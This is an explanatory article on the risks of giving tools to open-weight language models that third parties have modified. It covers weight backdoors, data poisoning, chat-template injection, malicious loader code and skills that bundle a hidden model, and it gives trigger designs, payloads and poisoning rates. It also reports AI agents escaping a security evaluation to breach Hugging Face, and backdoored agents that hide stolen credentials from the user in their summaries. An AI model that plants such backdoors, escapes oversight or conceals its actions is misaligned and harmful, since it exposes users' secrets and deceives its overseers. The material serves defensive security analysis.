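# Risks of giving tools and write access to language models tuned by unknown third parties

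## What third-party-tuned models are, and the argument against giving them tools

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so anyone can also alter the model and publish the result. A third-party-tuned model is an altered copy published by someone other than the original developer or the person now running it. People share these copies on public sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face, the best known. Hobbyists and companies mostly use them for ordinary reasons, to get a model that suits their language, subject or hardware. The harm a bad copy could do depends largely on what its user connects it to.

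Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant that runs on her own machine, so that her employer's source code never leaves it. On a model-sharing hub, she finds a modified version of a well-known model with nine billion parameters. The uploader, who goes by a nickname, claims that it performs better on programming tasks, and after an afternoon of testing she agrees. She connects the model to a coding agent, which gives it a shell on her laptop, where it can run any command she could type herself. The project folder contains a configuration file with the password to the company's customer database.

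The security company ProjectDiscovery has built the kind of model the hypothetical developer should worry about. In October 2026, its *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described hiding a behaviour in an open seven-billion-parameter model and running it in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The model answered ordinary requests normally, but when a phrase the company had chosen appeared, it sent the project's credentials to an outside address.

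### What people do to a published model

A language model consists of code and weights. Introducing its work on detecting tampered models, Microsoft describes the weights as large tables of numbers, which the code turns into output. A public-radio report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The comparison is fair, but the developer's model has nine billion weights, and none is labeled to show what it does.

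Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example shifts the model's numerical weights slightly towards reproducing it. Whoever runs the training chooses the examples, but anyone who downloads the model usually receives only the adjusted weights.

An adapter has a similar effect but leaves the original weights unchanged. In LoRA, the most common type, the publisher trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ for each table $W$ to be changed, and the software uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000 numbers to nearly 17 million, which is under one per cent. Adapter files are therefore small and easy to share. Merging combines the weights of several modified models, for instance by averaging them, in the hope of getting the strengths of each. A quantised build stores the same weights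 at lower precision. Nine billion parameters take about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 4.5 at 4 bits, so a model that would otherwise need a server can run on a laptop. Many of these builds come in a file format called GGUF.

Abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. Labonne (2024) explained the method to a wide audience in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. Labonne credited Arditi and colleagues with the underlying finding that refusal depends on one direction in the model's internal activity, the stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer. Subtracting that direction from the weights largely stops the refusals. ProjectDiscovery calls this a cheap fine-tune, but Labonne more accurately describes it as a change without retraining. WXXI News counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

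One person may have fine-tuned a downloaded model, a second merged it with another model, and a third quantised it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, says any of them could introduce a hidden behaviour, as could the original developer or anyone who breaks into the distribution service. Matsuoka also says that a model's country of origin is not evidence for or against a hidden behaviour.

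### From a model's text to an action on a computer

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model running in a loop with a program, called a harness, that acts on that text. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses for programming.

Suppose the developer asks for a list of the unfinished to-do notes in her project. The harness assembles a context from its standing instructions, a description of each available tool, her request, and a record of what has happened so far. The model uses this context to produce either a message to her or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Here the call would be a search command for the shell. The harness checks that the call has the proper form, runs it, and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next output from the longer context, and the loop continues until it produces a message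 to her instead of a tool call.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) write the same loop as three equations. At step $k$, the model with weights $\theta$ maps the context $c_k$ to an action, $a_k = f_\theta(c_k)$. The harness executes the action and obtains a result, $o_k = E(a_k)$. The context then grows to $c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k)$, where $\oplus$ means appending.

No step in this loop checks whether the action is a good idea. The check on form passes commands that delete files as well as commands that search them. Commands run with the harness's permissions, which, as Syros and colleagues note, are often the user's own. The developer can open the configuration file that contains the database password, so the shell can too. Syros and colleagues illustrate their attack with this kind of request for leftover to-do notes. Something in the search results triggers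 the hidden behaviour, the harness runs the attacker's command alongside the harmless search, and the closing message to the user mentions only the notes.

### Three things that "auditable" can mean

Anyone can inspect open weights, but whether anyone can audit them depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

A user may want to know whether the file on the laptop is the one the publisher released. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) or a digital signature will reveal any change made on the way. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in joint guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), advise companies to settle this before they test anything, and to record an unsigned model as an open risk. But when the publisher is known only by a nickname, a valid signature establishes only that the file arrived intact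 from whoever uses that nickname. Cisco's *models dont have passports* (2026) points out that even a respectable publisher's name doesn't identify everything that went into a model.

Benchmarks and trial runs show how a model behaves on the inputs someone has tested. They are useful for finding out whether the model writes poor code or whether tuning has weakened its safeguards, but they provide little evidence about how it behaves on untested inputs.

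The remaining question is whether the model is free of hidden conditional behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has built into the weights to appear only under a condition of their choosing. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour is the payload. Syros and colleagues state what the attacker wants as two requirements. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta^*$ the altered ones, $\tau(x)$ an input $x$ with the trigger added, and $\pi(y)$ the normal output $y$ rewritten to contain the payload. Then

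$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0), \qquad f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y).$$

Testing on ordinary inputs checks the left-hand condition, which a well-made backdoor is designed to satisfy. A clean model and a competently sabotaged one should therefore both test well. One backdoored model made by Syros and colleagues beat its clean original on one coding benchmark and came within two points of it on another, while its payload took effect in 96 per cent of triggered trials. They also made versions whose payload appeared only when the harness listed a specific tool, so an evaluator using a harness without that tool would have found nothing.

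The argument against giving these models tools is that it is hard to show that harmful behavior is absent. The developer in the example could verify the file and test the model for a month and still not know whether it was safe.

### Backdoors, injected instructions and mistakes

An agent may delete a database for very different reasons. One is a backdoor, as in ProjectDiscovery's model. Somebody put the cause in the model's weights beforehand, so it remains after the user clears the conversation and starts again.

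In prompt injection, the model's weights are unchanged from the developer's release, and the hostile instructions are in something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrated this with instructions scattered through a software library's source code. When Claude Code and Codex CLI, running unaltered commercial models, reviewed the library, the instructions led them to execute an outsider's code.

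Nobody intends an ordinary error. For example, a developer might ask a model that nobody has tampered with to delete old test records, and the model might write a deletion command whose condition also matches live customers' records.

Matsuoka observes that mechanisms like the first two can leave the same trace of tool calls but require different evidence and different repairs. Replacing the model removes a backdoor in its weights but leaves the poisoned document in place for the next model to read, and it helps with errors only if the new model makes fewer of them. Mistakes seen in testing are a fair guide to mistakes in use, as long as the tests resemble the work. Tests are not a similar guide to backdoors, because a backdoor's author chose when it would appear and had every reason to choose a condition that tests would not meet. All the cases share the same loop, so a harmful tool call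 does damage only if the harness carries it out, whatever the reason for the call.

### The argument and what would weaken it

The argument has four premises.

1. A stranger can install a hidden behaviour in a model at low cost.
2. The user cannot rule out that someone has done so.
3. The harness carries out the model's outputs with its own permissions.
4. Some of the effects are irreversible, and some go unnoticed.

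A user should therefore give a third-party-tuned model no more authority than she would give untrusted code. This argument does not depend on backdoored models being common or on any particular publisher being dishonest.

An attack can cost little. ProjectDiscovery needed an open model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The security firm AISLE reports in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that it planted the same backdoor in five models with one small fine-tune each. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes the researchers' method, Lazarus, which requires no training and rewires fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs matters little when the attacker writes the whole training set. The best counterevidence comes from Syros and colleagues'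 own attack. Fine-tuning alone, on a single processor, planted their backdoor but made the model worse at programming, and they needed a second stage of training on four processors to repair the damage. They conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, though they expect the difficulty to decrease. The premise would be much weaker if repeated attempts on the largest open models failed to keep both the backdoor reliable and the performance intact. It would also be weaker if hubs tied every upload to a verified person, since attackers would then risk prosecution.

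The argument depends most on its second premise, which is stronger for some kinds of modified model than for others. Syros and colleagues state that no established procedure certifies a downloaded model free of backdoors. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, works best where a trigger produces one fixed output. AISLE trained backdoors that respond to a subject rather than a phrase, so there is no string to search for. Comparison with the original model weakens the premise for some edits. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt, but that comparing the altered weights with the originals reveals edits like those of Lazarus. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, he said, while implanted neurons involve large changes in a few places.

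That concession matters, but how much depends on what the publisher was supposed to have done. For an unmodified copy, comparison with the original settles the matter, since any difference is a warning. A user who wants a quantised build can avoid the question by converting a verified original herself. She can avoid it in much the same way for abliteration, which tools now automate on an ordinary laptop. Fine-tunes are harder to check because their weights are supposed to differ from the original throughout. The difference contains whatever improvement the publisher advertised, and nobody has a dependable way to tell whether it contains anything else. A method that could do this, with a known miss rate against attackers who had studied it, would remove the second premise and most of the argument.

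The third premise describes a setting that users can change. Matsuoka points to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. According to its documentation, sandboxing (confining the agent's commands to a sealed-off environment) is off by default. With sandboxing on, the same model can reach far less, and a model on a machine with no tools and no network cannot send anything anywhere, whatever its weights contain. But the limit must be enforced outside the model. An instruction to leave the database alone is only more context, and a backdoored model may produce the forbidden call anyway.

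*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) gives an example of damage that nobody sees, in an attack on the open-source coding agent OpenHands. The attack hid malicious instructions in the template that formats the model's input and left the weights unchanged, but the effect on the user would be the same if they were in the weights. When asked to prepare a web application for release, the agent tidied the project and also inserted a link to a script on the attacker's server. Its explanation mentioned only the tidying. No part of OpenHands flagged the link, and the stolen credentials included a token that opened the victim's programming environment. For deletions and altered records, this premise would be weaker if the agent could not reach the backups and somebody read the logs. Those measures do much less for a stolen password, which the owner can replace only once she learns of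 the theft.

Matsuoka, reviewing evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public case of a dormant implant going on to cause destruction across many systems, and Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. The scan looked for malware and hidden instructions packed into model files and would miss a behaviour stored in the weights, so its failure to find any weight backdoors is very weak evidence that they are rare. Someone who keeps only a toy project on a spare laptop can reasonably accept this uncertainty, but it is a reason to limit a model connected to a customer database, particularly as some of the limits take little effort.

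The argument supports some restraint with every model, not only those tuned by strangers. The original developer could also have planted something harmful, and users of a closed commercial model cannot inspect its weights at all. But a third-party version adds at least one more person who had the opportunity, often someone anonymous, with no contract and no reputation to lose.

In another reply, a reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's post on the ProjectDiscovery experiment, *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), asked whether such a model is any worse than an ordinary program downloaded without checking its hash. It is worse in one respect, because an analyst can take a program apart and follow its instructions, while weights contain none. Otherwise the comparison is a good one, and it shows that the conclusion is modest, since people already run untrusted programs every day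 in containers that hold no passwords and have no route to the production database.

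## How modified models are distributed, and the code that travels with them

Several publishers had probably handled the coding model that the developer found on a hub, and the account she downloaded it from may only have copied somebody else's quantised build. Each publisher released a folder, which hubs call a repository, containing the weights, a configuration file with the model's dimensions, a vocabulary, a template for formatting conversations, a description page called a model card and sometimes program code. Each publisher could change any file in their own copy.

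### From the base release to a mirror

Companies that release open weights usually withhold the training data and much of the training method, so outsiders cannot rebuild the base model or check what went into it. They can still compare modified models with the base model, because it is a single set of weights from a known publisher.

The fine-tuner chooses the training examples and replaces the original model's weights. The model card may describe the examples, but nobody can confirm the description from the weights. If the fine-tuner publishes an adapter, the change is in a separate file. Once someone merges the adapter into the model, recovering the change requires subtracting the weights of the exact base model, which a card that names only a model family doesn't identify.

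The parents of a merged model can't be recovered from its weights alone. In the simplest kind of merge, each new weight is an average of two old ones, $w = \alpha a + (1-\alpha)b$. With equal shares, a weight of 0.3 could have come from 0.2 and 0.4, or from −1 and 1.6. If the person doing the merge records the exact parents and proportions, anyone can repeat the arithmetic and compare. Otherwise, users have to take the model's ancestry on trust, and that ancestry includes everyone who worked on either parent.

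Whoever makes the quantised build rounds every weight to a coarse grid. In a basic scheme with step $s$, the stored value is $\hat{w} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$, so with a step of 0.02 the weights 0.131 and 0.148 both become 0.14. The rounding is irreversible and the new file's hash has no relation to the old one's, so anyone checking the build has to repeat the conversion with the same tool and settings. An attacker can also train a model to behave normally at full precision and badly once quantised. The developer is therefore protected by doing the conversion herself only if she starts from a file she already trusts.

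A mirror is a copy of a model under another account or on another hub. The copied file may be identical to the original, and users can confirm this by comparing hashes while the original is still online. But the mirror lacks the original's upload history and the comments from users who noticed something odd. It also stays available after the first hub removes the original.

For most users, a model's name is the only record of who modified it and how. In November 2026 an account called Mir2k was offering a model named Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name suggests that an uploader called Huihui had abliterated a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba and that somebody had then converted it to GGUF, but it gives no sign that the file also contained a Windows trojan.

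### How large the hubs are, and what popularity proves

By Düzgün's count, Hugging Face held nearly 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026. It is less certain how many of these are modified versions of other models, but quantised builds give a lower bound because each is made from an earlier model. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, put their number at over 180,000 in January, about 88 per cent of them in GGUF format. That would be 5.5 per cent of even November's larger total, without counting fine-tunes, merges or adapters.

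Relatively few people make these conversions. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's study for the software company Splunk, counted 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, owned by just over 2,500 accounts, or roughly 60 models per account. Some of those accounts belong to well-known groups that convert other people's models in bulk. Someone converting that many models can check that each conversion runs, but is unlikely to know much about how each model behaves.

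Users who can't inspect a model often go by its popularity. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. An imitation soon reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the copy gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. It concluded that the download and like counts were almost certainly inflated.

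A script can inflate a model's download count by requesting its files repeatedly, and even an accurate count doesn't show whether anyone examined them. False popularity can also put a repository on the trending list, where real users will see it. A model that many identifiable people have used for months is somewhat more trustworthy, but only with regard to faults they would have noticed.

### Files that run code when they load

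The weights file, the code that loads it and the chat template can each carry ordinary malicious code or instructions. An attacker can add these to a repository without training anything.

Older models in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, often store their weights in a Python format called pickle. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function, so a tampered file can start a program while the weights are still loading. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such models, found by the security company ReversingLabs. Each opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the victim's machine. They had apparently been online for more than eight months because Hugging Face's scanner could not read the damaged files properly. Hugging Face removed them and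 improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a campaign.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a cruder example from the next year, a repository that contained no model, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. In three days it was downloaded 108 times, and every scanner on the site had either passed it or not yet finished. The file size alone was enough to show that it wasn't a real language model, which would take up at least hundreds of megabytes.

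The safetensors format closes this route. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each table, followed by the numbers, and it cannot express a function call. Recent versions of PyTorch also block arbitrary functions in pickle files by default. GGUF is also a data format. JFrog, a company that studies attacks on software supply chains, lists only one publicly known case in which merely loading a GGUF file could run code, through a flaw in old versions of one Python library. A safe format makes a file safe to load, but the weights in it can still contain a backdoor.

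### Code the user agrees to run

Hugging Face's Python library, transformers, has built-in code for common model designs. A model with a new design needs new code, so its repository includes Python files, and its configuration points the library to them. The library runs these files only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. The uploader's code then runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions, before any weights load.

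Refusing to run a publisher's code is often impractical. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run the publisher's code, either through this option or from a separate code repository. These models don't represent the site's three million, since prominent new releases are the most likely to need new code. But when a base model needs such code, the fine-tunes made from it usually do too. Users who are used to accepting a large laboratory's code then accept the same files from strangers, who could have edited any line.

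Many users don't understand what they are agreeing to when they let a model repository run custom code. Li and colleagues cite a study of five model-sharing platforms by Siddiq and others, who counted more than 45,000 repositories with such code. In over 600 developer discussions, they found many people who thought this permission only gave access to metadata. None of the five platforms ran the code in isolation. Only Hugging Face scanned it automatically, and the scan did not cover the logic in the files that define a model's structure.

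Li and colleagues demonstrate an attack in which the attacker controls only the model code. The victim is a company that downloads a model, fine-tunes it on private records on a machine with no network connection, and then offers the result as an online service. During training, the code finds passwords and access keys in the data and makes the model memorise them, without disturbing the figures the company would be watching. The attacker later queries the public service like any other customer and reads the secrets in its answers. In tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, exact recovery succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time. Cutting off the network during training doesn't prevent the attack, since nothing leaves until the model is in service. Deleting the code afterwards wouldn't help either, because by then the secrets are in the weights.

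The false Privacy Filter relied on users running a script, so it needed neither a new model design nor the special option. Its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run the script. HiddenLayer found that the script printed fake training output to look like a real loader, then quietly fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. Keeping the command there let the attacker change the attack without touching the repository. On Windows, the attack ended with a program that collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On macOS and Linux, the command failed silently. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine rather than try to clean it.

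Six repositories under another account contained nearly the same script. Five had names ending in GGUF or a variant of it, including ones presented as a merge, a distillation and an uncensored model. The attacker was evidently relying on people who look for modified models and are used to long names from unfamiliar accounts.

### Templates that rewrite every prompt

A chat model reads one continuous text. The chat template is a short program, written in the Jinja language, that turns the list of messages into that text and marks who wrote each part. It runs every time the user sends a message, and it can contain conditions, so anyone who edits it can make it add instructions to the prompt whenever the user's message contains certain words. These instructions appear where the operator's instructions normally go, and the user never sees them.

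The attacker leaves the original weights $\theta_0$ alone and replaces the template $T$ with an altered version $T^*$. As long as the condition isn't met, both templates produce the same text, so

$$f(T^*(x);\theta_0) = f(T(x);\theta_0).$$

A backdoor in the weights can only approximate the original's ordinary behaviour, whereas this one reproduces it exactly.

Fogel and researchers at Fujitsu tested the method on eighteen models from seven families, using about 72,000 queries. When the condition was met, factual accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent on average, and models set up to emit the attacker's web addresses did so more than 90 per cent of the time. Responses to ordinary prompts did not measurably change. Results varied by less than 5 per cent across four programs for running models, and the altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. The wrong answers were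 fluent and easy to believe. For example, a clean model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to enter the priesthood, while the altered one said he was to become a doctor. Models that were better at following instructions were also more susceptible, because the attack relies on the model following a hidden instruction.

A great advantage for defenders is that people can read templates. Hodgkinson showed that reviewing them is feasible for a whole hub. He took only the first 20 megabytes or so of each GGUF file, which contains the template, and removed duplicates. That left about 50 templates worth inspecting, none of them malicious. When the template in a file differed from the one shown on the repository's page, it was usually because the uploader had adapted the model to different software. He called template poisoning plausible but unexploited at the time.

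That was in January 2026. On 24 November an account on Hugging Face published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which combined all of these routes. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog found the same credential stealer in custom loader code and in two pickle files, along with a template designed to break out of the template language and run code. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built and uploaded the model. Who was directing the agent is unknown. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later the account uploaded another model, which had no weights and triggered no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories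 that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Up-to-date software would have stopped most of it. PyTorch's default setting blocks the pickle files, and transformers confines templates so they can't run outside code, although some model servers don't confine them. Neither protection helps a user who has allowed the repository's own code to run. The stealer also sent its data to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled, so a company firewall that allowed downloads from the hub could easily have let the stolen passwords out.

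### What a scan of 3.27 million repositories can see

Düzgün carried out his scan two days later for malspark, a security research group, which published the results on 27 November. The scan covered 572,184 chat templates without running any model. The five malicious models came from two accounts, and all were advertised as uncensored.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) relays findings that an account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The other two held working models with a Windows program attached after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF models does not read. Their templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the account replaced them with versions that made the models begin every reply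 with a command. Pasting that command into a Windows terminal would extract and start the program, which stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and webcam images, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Antivirus products and the hub's pickle scanners raised no alert.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model, plus a mirror on Ollama. When a very common phrase appeared, the model's template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with access to a Windows shell to download and run a script. An agent that runs commands without asking could do this without a user pasting anything. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

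These are real attacks on people who run modified models, but it is unclear how many people they harmed. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads and timdedid's for 482. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, gives a later total of 2,807, reached before Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November. Düzgün goes too far in calling the downloaders victims in the title, because copies of Mir2k's models downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but nothing to start it, and later copies still needed someone to paste the command. However, the total does not include the Ollama mirror or copies that people passed on themselves.

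A repository's publisher can change it after a scan, so a clean result applies only to the exact version scanned. Mir2k's templates, for example, were clean on 25 November. Users can request a specific version, which at least ensures that they get the files that were checked. A scan may also miss malicious code that is disguised or stored elsewhere. In one of the two models, the attacker had compressed the program so that it did not look like one, and the Privacy Filter copy used a harmless-looking script that fetched its malware from elsewhere.

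The results also depend on what counts as malicious. A project called *Canary* claims to have found 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, far more than Düzgün found in a much larger collection. It looked for templates that change a model's answers in any hidden way, which may explain the gap. However, its figure deserves little weight because the project is anonymous and undated.

Düzgün also released a tool that removes attached programs and suspicious instructions from a GGUF file and writes a clean copy with identical weights. This fully repairs files altered by the attacks he found, but it doesn't remove behaviour trained into the weights, which the scan also misses. Switching from GGUF to safetensors doesn't protect a user from altered templates because, as 黃 notes, safetensors models take their templates from a separate file.

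### Whether the July 2026 breach changed any models

An intruder with control of the hub could alter a model without its publisher knowing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they got in through a malicious dataset that exploited a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset and a template in the dataset's configuration. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Users face similar dangers from code and templates when they load a stranger's model.

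Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the small applications it hosts), and said it had verified that its published software packages were clean. A later account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the evaluation's exercises and their solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the absence of unauthorised changes in the records does not prove that the agents never had the ability to make any. There is no documented case of a hosted model being altered in the breach, but only people who recorded a model's hash before July can check this for themselves, for that model, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

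### Models inside agent add-ons

A user who refuses every modified model on a hub can still end up running one that came inside an agent add-on. Many agents accept add-ons called skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Some skills include a small model, and the person installing the skill may not consider that they are also installing a model from a stranger.

In *BADSKILL*, Tie, Shi and colleagues (2026) built skills of this kind for a simulated environment resembling OpenClaw. The skill turns a user's request into parameters, such as a file format and a length, and the bundled model gives them a score $p$. If $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the skill does its advertised job; otherwise it runs the attacker's code. A combination of ordinary parameter values raises the score, so the trigger doesn't need an odd word or phrase. The training data also included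 near misses, in which all but one of the values matched, to prevent accidental activations that could reveal the attack.

The researchers tested eight models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, on eight backdoored skills and five harmless ones for comparison. Depending on the model, an average of 97.5 to 99.5 per cent of triggered requests ran the hidden code. Accuracy on all other requests fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The hidden code only wrote a marker file, and nobody has shown the attack working against real users' machines and precautions. However, attackers already use skills. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious skills from only 13 accounts on ClawHub, a site for sharing OpenClaw skills.

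This design has a weakness that the paper doesn't dwell on. The bundled model produces only a score, so the harmful code has to be somewhere in the skill, where a careful reader could find it. The reader could not find the condition that triggers the code, because that is in the model's weights. A large language model connected to a shell doesn't have this weakness, since it can write the harmful command itself when the condition is met.

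## How a hidden behaviour is trained into a model's weights

An attacker usually puts a backdoor into a model's weights by fine-tuning, the same method an honest publisher uses to improve a model. Most of the training examples show ordinary work. In the rest, a condition the attacker chose is present and the model does what the attacker wants.

### One policy with two rules

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. The observation $o$ is whatever the model has in its context at that step, such as a request, a web page or the result of a tool call. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoored policy with weights $\theta$ and trigger $t$ as

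$$\pi_\theta(o) = \begin{cases} \pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t \in o,\\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi^{*}$ does the user's task and $\pi^{\dagger}$ carries out the payload. The formula reads like a line of a program, but there is no such line in the model file. It only describes how the weights behave.

Matsuoka uses a broader condition, a function $T(x,e,m,h)$ that equals 1 when the trigger is present. The function depends on the user's input $x$, the surroundings $e$ (such as retrieved documents), the stored memory $m$ and the harness $h$. Such a trigger can build up over several turns of conversation.

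Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For each example the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the example's action $a$ after the input $o$. Suppose one example in forty contains the trigger and the attacker's action. A model that ignored the trigger would do best by giving that action a probability of 2.5 per cent in every case, for an average loss of about 0.12 on this choice. Using the trigger to tell the cases apart could bring the loss close to zero. Training therefore pushes the weights towards producing the attacker's action only when the trigger is present, as it would towards any other pattern that helps to predict the examples.

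The clean examples hide the poisoned ones and also teach the model when to leave the payload out. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) removed the part of one training objective that rewarded normal behaviour. The payload then appeared on 87 per cent of inputs without the trigger, often enough for any user to notice.

### Dates, places and voices as triggers

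Any feature of the input that a model can recognise can serve as a trigger. In the best-known early example, described in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), Hubinger and colleagues trained models in 2024 to behave helpfully or harmfully depending on the current year given in their instructions.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a range of backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The triggers included a city, a block of network addresses, a language and a formal style of writing. The payloads included deleting a file, changing a bank password and transferring money. Any trigger could be paired with any payload, and each combination produced the payload in nearly 100 per cent of triggered cases and in none of the untriggered ones.

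The trigger can also come from the machine the agent is working on. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a model altered with Lazarus, Microsoft's neuron-editing method. The model repaired a web server normally for three turns, then produced the attacker's command when the server returned a common connection error.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to give a false transcript whenever the actor Judi Dench was speaking. They used as little as two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with cloned speech. On recordings not used in training, the attack worked 90.2 per cent of the time with one model and 97.0 per cent with another. For other speakers, the false transcript appeared in 1.7 and 0 per cent of cases respectively. In a further test, the speech model added to the transcript a request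 to transfer $5,000, then passed it to an agent running an unaltered commercial model. The agents made the transfer, inside a sandbox, in up to 87.5 per cent of cases. Anyone reading the transcript would see the request but could not tell from it that the speaker's voice had caused it.

With triggers like these, the attacker needs no access to the victim after publishing the model, because the victim activates the trigger by speaking, or by working in the right city or year. Natural triggers are also easier to install than random ones. Boisvert and colleagues compared a plausible piece of web-page text with a string of meaningless identifiers of the same length, with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. The plausible text produced the payload in 98.2 per cent of tasks and the random string in 8.4 per cent. Poisoning a quarter of the data raised the random string's rate to 59 per cent,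 but made the model noticeably worse at its tasks.

### Three ways into an agent's training

*Malice in Agentland* follows the backdoor through the whole process of making an agent, in which the attacker may not be the person doing the fine-tuning. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested agents on τ-Bench, where an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools, and on WebArena, where it operates websites. The payload was a call that sent private information to an outside server. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent made that call to the attacker's address at any point in the task.

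An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour by contributing poisoned examples to somebody else's training set. For the shop tasks, Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned records to 4,000 clean records of an agent completing its work. The attack never succeeded with 40 poisoned records, but it succeeded in about 1 per cent of tasks with 80 and in 97.1 per cent with 100. For the web tasks, where the training set had 45,000 examples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and 454 produced a success rate of 99.1 per cent. The poisoned agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

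An attacker can also publish a backdoored base model. A developer may then download it and fine-tune it on clean data, perhaps expecting the new training to replace any earlier behaviour. On the tool-use benchmark, the attack success rate stayed above 90 per cent after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On the web tasks it stayed at 100 per cent, even though the clean data was the original training set with the poisoned examples removed. However, these backdoors were unusually strong, because the researchers had poisoned half of the examples for the tool-use model and a quarter for the web model.

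They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. This time they began with a model trained on data that was 5 per cent poisoned. Three rounds of training on 200 clean shop tasks raised its success at ordinary work from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, but attack success only fell from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the training never penalised the model's response to it.

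The third entry point is the environment where training records are collected, and using it doesn't require the attacker to supply data or a model. Developers often let a powerful "teacher" model work in a real environment, then train a cheaper "student" on records of what the teacher did. An attacker who controls one web page or tool in that environment can plant a prompt injection there. If the teacher follows the injected instructions, the record of what it did goes into the student's training data.

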